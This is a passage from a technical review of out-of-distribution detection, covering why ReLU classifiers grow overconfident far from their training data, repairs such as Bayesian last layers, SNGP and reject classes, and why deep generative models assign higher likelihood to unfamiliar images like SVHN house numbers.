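| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
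| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

The new objective sharply reduced confidence, even on house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on, and it did not increase the test error. But confidence did not fall on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, and the AUROC for telling the two sets apart stayed at about 0.85. A network trained on ordinary noise could also still be overconfident on slightly altered noise.

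To test the theorem, they multiplied random images by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial noise training | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |

Adversarial noise training usually raised the factor, enormously so for MNIST, but it never removed the effect, as the theorem predicts.

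Real images cannot be scaled in this way because each pixel has a maximum brightness. If an image already contains a fully bright pixel, multiplying it by more than 1 no longer gives a valid image. The ray in the proof may enter its last region only beyond that limit. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem therefore implies nothing about a network's confidence on any actual image, however strange.

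Hein and colleagues found separately, by experiment, that real networks are overconfident within the range of valid images. When they brought the scaled noise back into that range, the ordinary networks were more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images on every dataset. With adversarial noise training, the share was 50.2% for SVHN and at most 3.4% for the other three datasets.

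The theorem is more directly relevant to inputs without a natural maximum, such as elapsed time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a point in time. On synthetic and real data, the predictions reached their limiting behavior only a few years beyond the observed time points, so the limit can matter in practice.

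### Averaging over uncertain weights

One repair keeps the ReLU network but drops the assumption that its weights are known exactly. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions they produce. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. If the original score is f(x) and its variance across the possible weights is v(x), averaging changes the score to approximately

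z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))

Far along a ray, f(x) grows in proportion to s and v(x) in proportion to s². The numerator and denominator of z(x) grow at the same rate, so z(x) levels off and the confidence stays below 1. The predicted labels do not change because z(x) always has the same sign as f(x).

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. In the example of two bell curves, the score is 2x. If the weight of 2 has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence can never exceed 0.96. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be with more training data, the limit is 0.9999999. This supports the objection of Li and colleagues that uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears as the training set grows. A standard deviation of 5 lowers the limit to 0.65, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 1, an ordinary input, from 0.88 to 0.65.

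The amount of uncertainty must therefore be chosen carefully. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on random noise. Using random noise again requires a guess about what OOD inputs look like.

They also proved that it is enough to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, which takes little computation and works on an already trained network. In tests on noise images multiplied by 2,000, this method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. It failed on a ten-class MNIST network, whose confidence in the noise was still 99.9%, with an AUROC of only 0.096. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only two classes. Treating all the layers as uncertain worked better on MNIST, lowering the confidence to 55.6% and raising the AUROC to 0.973. On real photographs, the last-layer method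 helped much less, raising the AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 only from 0.958 to 0.964.

In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig traced the remaining overconfidence to the variance, which grows only as s² in a network with finitely many ReLU units. They added the uncertainty of infinitely many further units, with creases further and further from the origin, so that the variance grows as s³. The score z(x) then shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. The proof relies on the same kind of approximation as the formula for z(x).

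How quickly the confidence falls depends on how much variance one adds. If we add 0.01x³ to the variance in the bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 1, the confidence is still 0.91 at x = 100 and doesn't fall to 0.58 until x = 10,000. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the extra variance to the network's internal representations, where strange images can be further from familiar ones than they are in pixel space. Averaged over five OOD test sets, this reduced the FPR95 of their last-layer method from 24.8% to 3.9% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (29.8% to 29.6%) unless they also used noise images to set the amount of variance, which reduced the FPR95 to 24.2%.

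### Adding densities with known tails

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a ReLU classifier with two input densities, one for familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that an input is familiar. The combined model outputs

p(y|x) = p(familiar|x) × softmax(f(x))ᵧ + p(OOD|x) × 1/K

so it trusts the network on familiar inputs and moves towards equal probabilities on the rest. This resembles Smyth's formula for the antennas, except that Smyth gave the remaining probability to an "unknown" class.

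Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves. If every curve in the OOD density is wider than every curve in the familiar one, the familiar density falls off faster, so p(familiar|x) tends to zero far from the data. The confidence then provably tends to 1/K, even though the model still contains a ReLU network. Meinke and Hein avoided more powerful generative models because there is no direct way to control the densities those models assign to distant inputs.

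They can also limit the confidence throughout a ball around a given input, which none of the other repairs can do. In one test, they chose balls around noise images so that their model's confidence was guaranteed to be less than 11% for ten classes everywhere in each ball. They then searched the same balls for images that would fool other detection methods, and each of those methods failed on at least one dataset.

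A density over the representation can give a similar guarantee. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem of this kind for a ReLU network followed by a density model. In the last region along a ray, the representation usually moves off in a straight line. A linear output layer turns this growth into high confidence, but a density that falls off in every direction approaches zero. The theorem requires the rows of the network's matrix in that region to be linearly independent, which ensures that the representation keeps growing along almost every ray.

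### Networks that preserve distance

Liu and colleagues first ask what a classifier should output where it has no data. They treat this as a game in which the model picks its probabilities and an opponent then picks the label that causes the largest loss. The safest choice is to give every class the same probability. With ten classes, the cross-entropy loss is then log 10, or about 2.30, whichever label the opponent picks. A model that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine can have a loss of 6.80.

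The argument assumes the worst case. As Liu and colleagues note, a classifier trained on trucks but not pickup trucks can sensibly give "truck" a higher probability when the input is a pickup. Equal probabilities would also be too cautious under a mild covariate shift, where one of the known labels is still right.

To fall back on equal probabilities at the right time, a model needs some measure of how far an input is from the training data. An ordinary output layer measures distance from the boundaries between classes instead. Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), makes two changes:

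- It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases as a representation moves away from those of the training examples.
- It limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, so that inputs that are far apart are less likely to end up with the same representation.

The second change works best in residual networks, where each block outputs x + g(x). Suppose that g's outputs for any two inputs are at most a times as far apart as the inputs, with a below 1. Each block then multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a, and n blocks multiply it by a factor between (1 − a)ⁿ and (1 + a)ⁿ.

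This guarantee can be very loose. With ten blocks and a = 0.9, distances can shrink by a factor of up to ten billion or grow by a factor of up to about 600. With a = 0.1, distances are multiplied by between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block then changes its input so little that the network can learn much less. The proof also requires the representation to have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true in practice. Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately. In their two-dimensional demonstration, either change alone left regions of high confidence away from the training data, while both together removed them.

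The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network, but notes that it misses the uncertainty that arises because training can reach several quite different solutions. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tested the limit on stretching separately by adding it to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from one network's features. This raised the correlation between their uncertainty estimates and the true risk of error by 0.10 to 0.11.

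High-dimensional inputs remain difficult. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025), SNGP's distance-awareness score fell from 0.90 with 20 image components as inputs to 0.59 with 200, while a network built from splines (smooth piecewise curves) stayed at 0.97. These spline networks have a different guarantee: their prediction error stays below a limit that grows with distance from the data. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) is an attempt to restore guarantees of this kind for high-dimensional spline networks.

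### Adding a class with a faster-growing logit

The theorem implies that some class must dominate each of the outer regions. With a reject class, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, that class can be "none of these". Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues tested this in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), using two clusters of points on a plane and OOD training examples placed just outside them. A network trained to give those examples equal class probabilities was still highly confident about many points further away. A network with a reject class correctly rejected the distant points.

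When the OOD training examples covered the whole test area instead, both networks worked. Vernekar and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the network will choose the reject class in every outer region. When they tried to generate suitable training examples automatically, the examples covered only part of the clusters' edges, even in two dimensions.

Rashid and colleagues turned the idea into a guarantee by changing the formula for the extra logit. The logits of the known classes remain linear in the representation, but the logit of the reject class is a weighted sum of the squared features, with weights that must be positive. For example, with a single feature h, a known class might have the logit 2h and the reject class 0.1h² − 5. At h = 10, the known class has the larger logit, 20 compared with 5. At h = 30, the reject class has the larger logit, 85 compared with 60. In a ReLU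 network whose representation keeps growing along the ray, the reject class eventually has the largest logit, and its probability tends to 1. The guarantee does not specify how far away this happens, which depends on the trained weights.

*ContraMap* (2026) makes a similar argument for a method that maps a robot's surroundings and trains an extra class on artificial noise. If the density of familiar inputs falls steadily with distance from the data, the correct probability of the noise class rises with distance. But a trained network may not match this ideal posterior where its training included no noise.

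Rashid and colleagues compared several methods on random images multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic OOD test sets, two of which were noise. The table gives the FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both reject classes were trained on a large collection of other images.

| | Scaled random images | Realistic test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Density over the representation | 0% | 38.0% |
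| Ordinary reject class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Reject class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The 20% is an average over five runs, and its error bar matches what we would see if four runs rejected all the scaled images and one accepted them all. Without a guarantee, success far from the data depended partly on luck. But on the realistic images, the two reject classes did equally well within the margin of error, and the density did much worse despite its perfect score on the scaled images.

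### How much each explains

The table summarises what the proofs establish about confidence in the known classes as an input moves ever further from the data.

| Repair | Limit of the confidence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights (Kristiadi and colleagues) | Less than 1 | Two classes; approximate averaging |
| Infinitely many extra features (Kristiadi and colleagues) | 1/K | Approximate averaging |
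| Two input densities (Meinke and Hein) | 1/K | The OOD density is the wider one |
| SNGP (Liu and colleagues) | No strict guarantee in practice | Hidden layers preserve distance only approximately |
| Ordinary reject class (Vernekar and colleagues) | No guarantee | None |
| Squared reject class (Rashid and colleagues) | 0 | ReLU network whose representation keeps growing |

Very far from the data, the form of the network matters more than the objective. ReLU and RBF networks can minimize the same cross-entropy on the same labels, yet the ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 and the RBF network's tends to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Generative training alone would not change this, as the example of two equal bell curves shows. The objective contributes by leaving the network's default behavior uncorrected where there is no data.

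The objective matters more for realistic images. Noise training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.327 without changing its architecture. The results for reject classes also suggest that performance on realistic images depends more on the training examples than on any guarantee about the limit.

The critics are therefore right that ordinary cross-entropy does not teach a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But a classifier can become uncertain far from its data without a model of p(x) if it is given some other assumption, such as a measure of distance or a set of example outliers. The labels of familiar inputs do not supply one.

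## Do learned input densities flag unfamiliar inputs?

Bishop's rule assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a low density. By 2018 deep generative models could model photographs, and many researchers expected their densities to flag the inputs on which discriminative classifiers are overconfident. But on several standard pairs of image datasets, the models assigned higher densities to unfamiliar images than to the training data.

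### Higher density for house numbers than for training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and computed the density it assigned to the house numbers in SVHN. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

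| | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from the other dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lossless compression program built on the model would need roughly that many bits per value, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values, so the gap of 3.464 − 2.389 = 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical SVHN house number therefore had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

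The whole distribution of densities was higher for SVHN, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same reversal, as did flows trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. SVHN had the higher density throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single flat color had the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the flow trained on CIFAR-10.

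The effect is not symmetric. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured both directions with Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that flags low-density inputs as unfamiliar.

| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
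| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

An AUROC of 0.06 means that the detector ranked the house number as more familiar than the photograph in 94% of pairs. Treating high density as a sign of unfamiliarity would correct those rankings but make the ones that were already right wrong.

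### Variance, entropy and the number of dimensions

Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs have many independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this exactly. Unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a variance of only 0.5, so they lie closer to the peak of the density. For inputs with variance v, the average log density per feature is −½ log 2π − v/2, which is −1.42 for the familiar inputs and −1.17 for the unfamiliar ones. This difference of 0.25 per feature adds up over many features.

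| Number of features | AUROC, trained on the wider distribution | AUROC, trained on the narrower distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 |

Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a similar argument fits their flows. A flow's log density has two parts, one for where the flow sends the image and one for how much the flow stretches the space around the image. The stretching part seemed to cause SVHN's higher density, so they trained a version of Glow that stretches the space equally everywhere. SVHN still had the higher density. They then approximated this simpler flow's log density by a quadratic function around the average image, since the two datasets have nearly the same average. The quadratic curves downwards whatever the flow's parameters are, so a dataset with less variance gets a higher average density. Summed over all pixels,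 SVHN's variance is lower than CIFAR-10's by 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 in the three color channels.

The formula predicts higher density for SVHN even when the flow is trained on SVHN, which is correct, so it also accounts for the asymmetry. It further predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey raises an image's density, and this happened for both datasets. However, the approximation is accurate only near the average image and does not cover the ordinary version of Glow, in which the reversal first appeared.

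A more general account uses the entropy H, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the OOD distribution and m the model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022):

average of log m over P − average of log m over Q = KL(Q‖m) − KL(P‖m) + H(Q) − H(P)

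KL(Q‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over Q of log(Q's density / m's density). It is large when the model gives Q's inputs much less density than Q does. For a well-fitted model, KL(P‖m) is close to zero, so the average log density is higher for the OOD inputs than for inputs from P whenever the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖m). In the bell-curve example, the entropies differ by 0.35 per feature and the divergence is 0.10, so the average log density is 0.25 per feature higher for the OOD inputs.

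Entropy is a property of a distribution, so the complexity of a single image needs a substitute measure. Serrà and colleagues (2020) used the image's file size after compression with a general-purpose compressor such as PNG, and found that simpler images got higher densities.

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. With flows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC started near 0, rose steadily with the amount of noise, and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. That is two to three of the 256 brightness levels, which a viewer would hardly notice. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, though, because noise also makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbors and makes the images less like natural ones.

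The number of dimensions matters for real images much as it does in the bell-curve example. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, reduced images to a chosen number of roughly independent components before training a flow on them. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, cutting the components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-100, the same cut lowered it from 0.99 to 0.86. Both results moved towards 0.5, the score for guessing, but the flow trained on CIFAR-100 still tended to assign higher densities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-100 images.

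### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows to find out what they had learned. RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves half the values in an image as they are and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for every value in the other half:

new value = (old value + t) × eˢ

The log density includes the sum of all the s terms, so large scales raise it. Outputs far from zero lower it, so a large s raises the density overall only if −t is close to the old value. An image therefore gets a high density when the layers can predict its hidden values from the visible ones. If the typical prediction error halves, the scale can double without pushing the outputs further from zero, which adds one bit per predicted value. The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is roughly what we would expect if the flow predicted house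 numbers about twice as accurately as photographs.

Many flow layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbors of similar color. Copying those neighbors predicts the hidden pixels well in any smooth image. A RealNVP flow trained only on images of clothing could also predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the image instead. The first layer could not predict the missing half of a digit, but the later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly. The first layer had mixed information about one half into the other, and the later layers had learned to decode it. To block both shortcuts, they tried a masking pattern in which information has to pass through several layers before it returns to the same part of the image. They also tried adding a narrow layer of 10 to 150 units to the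 prediction network. With the new pattern or a narrow enough layer, flows trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average density than digits. Flows trained on faces improved too, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

Flows have enough capacity to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 separated the two datasets cleanly when its training objective also penalized high density on SVHN images. When the penalty applied to CelebA images instead, the flow still gave SVHN about the same density as CIFAR-10. As with classifiers trained on example outliers, the improvement depended on which outliers the researchers chose.

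The details of coupling layers can't fully explain the failure, because autoregressive models and variational autoencoders also fail and do not have them. The reliance on neighboring pixels may be more general, since an autoregressive image model also predicts each pixel from others. Architecture still matters. In Kim and Yoon's test of clothing against digits, a residual flow, which has no coupling layers, reached an AUROC of 0.88. It failed as badly as the others on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In their later paper on typical sets, Nalisnick and colleagues also found that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

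These explanations overlap heavily. A smooth image tends to have low variance, a small compressed file and predictable pixels, so a test that changes one of these properties usually changes the others too.

### How small an error is enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to estimation error. One source is a model too simple for its data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with one-dimensional data that are rare around zero. The best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 0, so its density is highest where the data are rare.

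A flexible model avoids that mistake, but its training data do not determine its density elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training set, another density has the same value at every training image, and so the same training likelihood, but a value as high as one likes at the outside images. To construct it, they draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half the probability, and move the rest to the outside images. Cross-entropy training similarly does not determine a classifier's outputs away from its training data.

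That construction would fail on held-out images because it gives them zero density, but a mixture of two models would avoid this problem. Suppose the first model is as good as Glow on CIFAR-10 test images and gives house numbers zero density. The second is a flow trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which it encodes at 2.057 bits per dimension, or about 6,320 bits per image. If the flow has a weight of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture would practically never generate a house number, and its density for CIFAR-10 images would be essentially unchanged, at about 10,640 bits per image. But that weight adds only 332 bits for a house number, so the mixture would encode one in at most about 6,650 bits.

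An error of one part in 10¹⁰⁰ is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, and no realistic amount of familiar data could reveal such an error. This also fits the conclusion of *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) that the earlier failures of density alone are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. The paper's outlier test, a generalization of the typical-set test, worked well on the image pairs where density alone had failed.

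The house numbers in the mixture get a high density because their tiny share of the probability occupies an even smaller volume. Kamkari and colleagues (2024), whose method Kim, Phee and Yoon summarize, measure an image's simplicity by its local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which images vary around it. Images that vary in fewer directions occupy a thinner region, which tends to raise their density. The method sets one threshold for the density and another for the local dimension. SVHN as a whole also has a lower estimated intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10, at 19 compared with 26 by one estimator and 7 compared with 11 by another.

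### Correcting the density

If density mostly reflects how simple an image is, one remedy is to subtract the simplicity. Serrà and colleagues compare the number of bits the model needs for an image with the number a general-purpose compressor needs:

strangeness = −log₂ p(x) − (compressed size of x in bits)

Suppose a photograph takes 10,600 bits to encode with the model and 18,000 with the compressor, while a house number takes 7,300 and 12,000. The model saves 7,400 bits on the photograph and 4,700 on the house number, so the house number counts as less familiar. Ren and colleagues (2019) attributed the failure to backgrounds, which contribute most of an image's likelihood. They divided p(x) by the density from a second model meant to capture only background statistics.

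Both corrections compare p(x) with a reference density, on the assumption that whatever the reference captures is irrelevant to whether an input is familiar. Kim and Yoon tested the two corrections and a typicality test on the same residual flow. The table gives the AUROC for seven of their ten dataset pairs.

| Trained on | Tested against | Density alone | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Typicality test |
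|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

The corrections helped most where density alone had performed worst. They made detection much worse when a flow trained on digits had to detect clothing. Images of clothing are more complex than digits, so subtracting complexity removed a valid clue that they were unfamiliar. A user would have to know in advance whether the unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than the familiar ones.

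Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to every test image before computing its density. The noise is stronger for images that a separate network, trained on ImageNet, scores as less similar to the training images. The method's AUROC was at least 0.92 on all ten pairs, but the flow contributed almost nothing beyond the similarity score. The score alone did as well or better on nine of the pairs, and the method worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise and none of the image.

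To show that it can contribute, Kim and Yoon replaced the similarity scores with random numbers that had an AUROC of about 0.76. The full method then reached 0.78 to 0.82. This is weak evidence because they used flows trained on SVHN, and those flows' unmodified densities had already scored above 0.99 on the same three pairs.

### Densities over learned representations

The similarity score worked because it compared learned features instead of pixels, and a density can use the same features. Kirichenko and colleagues passed CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN images through a network trained on ImageNet and fitted RealNVP flows to their representations. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and for the other five combinations it was above 0.999. The representations had 1,792 features, more than half the number of values in an image, so a lower dimension can't explain all of the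 improvement.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, repeated this on a larger scale with a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model. When trained directly on CIFAR-10 images, it too gave house numbers a higher density. They then trained diffusion models on the representations of ImageNet photographs. Such a model can transform a representation smoothly into random noise, and adding up the changes in volume along the way gives an estimate of log p(x).

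They compared three encoders (networks that produce representations), each already trained without labels by its developers. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are trained differently, and DINOv2 also learned from a much larger collection of images. The two rival detectors also need no labels. One measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training representation, and the other how far a representation lies from the main directions in which the training representations vary. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four sets of OOD photographs.

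| Encoder | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbors | Departure from main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of detector. MAE and DINO have the same architecture and training images, so the large difference between them must come from how they were trained. With MAE, all three detectors did worse than guessing on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. With DINOv2, the density and the nearest-neighbor distance had nearly the same AUROC, and the distance had a slightly better FPR95 (30.5% compared with 32.2%).

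Images of tissue samples gave a similar result when the task was to detect tumors after training only on healthy tissue. The density's AUROC was 0.61 with DINO's representations, but 0.89 and 0.81 with representations from two encoders trained on medical images.

Ding and colleagues also tested the density on six encoders trained with labels. It clearly beat nearest neighbors on a Vision Transformer, by 0.952 to 0.925, but nearest neighbors did better on the other five, for example by 0.897 to 0.832 on a ResNet. Ding and colleagues suggest that the density performs poorly when representations have many features, as they do in the ResNet and two other convolutional networks. But it also did worse than nearest neighbors on DeiT, whose representations have 768 features, the same number as the Vision Transformer's.

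These results show that density can work well in the right space, but not that it works better than a plain measure of distance. The encoders also bring in outside knowledge, because a network trained on ImageNet or on 142 million other images has learned distinctions that it might never have learned from the detector's own training set, and it may have seen images like the OOD ones.

A density model that fits the data better does not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs better, even in the same feature space. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet's representations of ImageNet, using the features' measured covariance. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all features as independent and equally variable. At every step, the fit got worse and detection improved. One possible reason is that a fitted covariance gives little weight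 to directions in which familiar images vary a lot, and new classes may differ from the old ones along those directions.

Ding and colleagues found the opposite with DINOv2. They trained diffusion models with randomly chosen settings, and those that fitted held-out familiar representations better also detected OOD images better. The two experiments used different encoders and different kinds of model, so both results can be right. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA images and tested them against CIFAR-10. A flow's fit to the faces was not strongly related to how well it detected the CIFAR-10 images. The model that best fits familiar data is therefore not necessarily the best detector.

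A density over a classifier's features may also help predict the classifier's mistakes. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that errors tended to occur on inputs whose features had low probability under their generative model. They applied this to ordinary test-set mistakes, images altered to fool the classifier, and OOD inputs.

### Data in tables

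Density does much better on tabular data, such as medical measurements or sensor readings. Kim, Phee and Yoon trained a simple flow on each of the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a benchmark for detecting anomalies. The flows had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal is rare in such data, but their definition of a reversal is strict. Most of the 13 rival methods must beat the flow, and even the smallest winning margin must exceed a set threshold, so a single narrow win rules out a reversal. Their main thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, but the largest margin by which any rival beat the flow on any dataset was 0.166, so no dataset could have qualified. A simple count is more informative and still supports their conclusion. The flow's AUROC was below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, where it was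 0.465 and eight of the 13 rivals were also below 0.5. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same datasets.

The explanations for images predict this difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, so small differences in log density add up across fewer features. The features are also less redundant. By one estimate, the intrinsic dimension of four tabular datasets was 39% to 81% of the number of features, compared with less than 2% for four image datasets.

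A density that ranks inputs in the right order can still be a weak detector. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) used probabilistic circuits, which are generative models that combine simple distributions through weighted sums and products so that many probabilities can be calculated exactly. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained a circuit on one class and tested it on the others. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the circuit's likelihood flagged only 9% of single inputs from a new class and 28% of batches of ten inputs from the same new class.

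They improved on this by using more of the circuit. Each node inside it gives the probability of some subset of the features. Their method averages these probabilities over a batch and compares the averages with the values expected for familiar data. It flagged 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 100. But it flagged only 4% of single inputs, no more than the false-alarm rate. A single input gave too little evidence, just as one roll can't show that a die always lands on 4.

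Large batches also reveal errors in the model, which can cause false alarms. With batches of 1,000 familiar inputs, the false-alarm rate was 45% for the circuit's overall likelihood and 18% for the node-by-node method. On MNIST digits, with batches of the same size, the node-by-node method's rate was 18% for 7 × 7-pixel images and 82% for the full 28 × 28 images, whose distribution is much harder to model.

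## Do trained classifiers carry a usable signal of familiarity?

A density model has to be trained separately, but many detectors reuse numbers that an ordinary classifier already computes. They rely on these numbers being different when the input is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues' test with digits and Omniglot characters showed that confidence alone carries some signal.

### Four scores from one network

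Let fₖ(x) be the logit of class k and h(x) the representation. Four scores are in common use, and with each of them the detector rejects inputs that score too low:

- The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence, maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016.
- The maximum logit is maxₖ fₖ(x), the largest raw score before softmax.
- The negative energy is log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), also called the log-sum-exp of the logits.
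- The Mahalanobis score is maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ), where μₖ is the average representation of class k in the training data and Σ is the covariance of the features within classes.

The logits in Jurafsky and Martin's softmax example are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Their maximum is 3.2, their log-sum-exp is 3.50 and the confidence is 0.74. The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp (here −0.30), so adding 10 to every logit raises both the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp by 10 but leaves the confidence unchanged.

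Liu, Owens and colleagues argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) that this subtraction discards useful information. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on an image of a house number, but the negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD test sets, using energy instead of confidence cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets, so the benefit depended on the choice of threshold.

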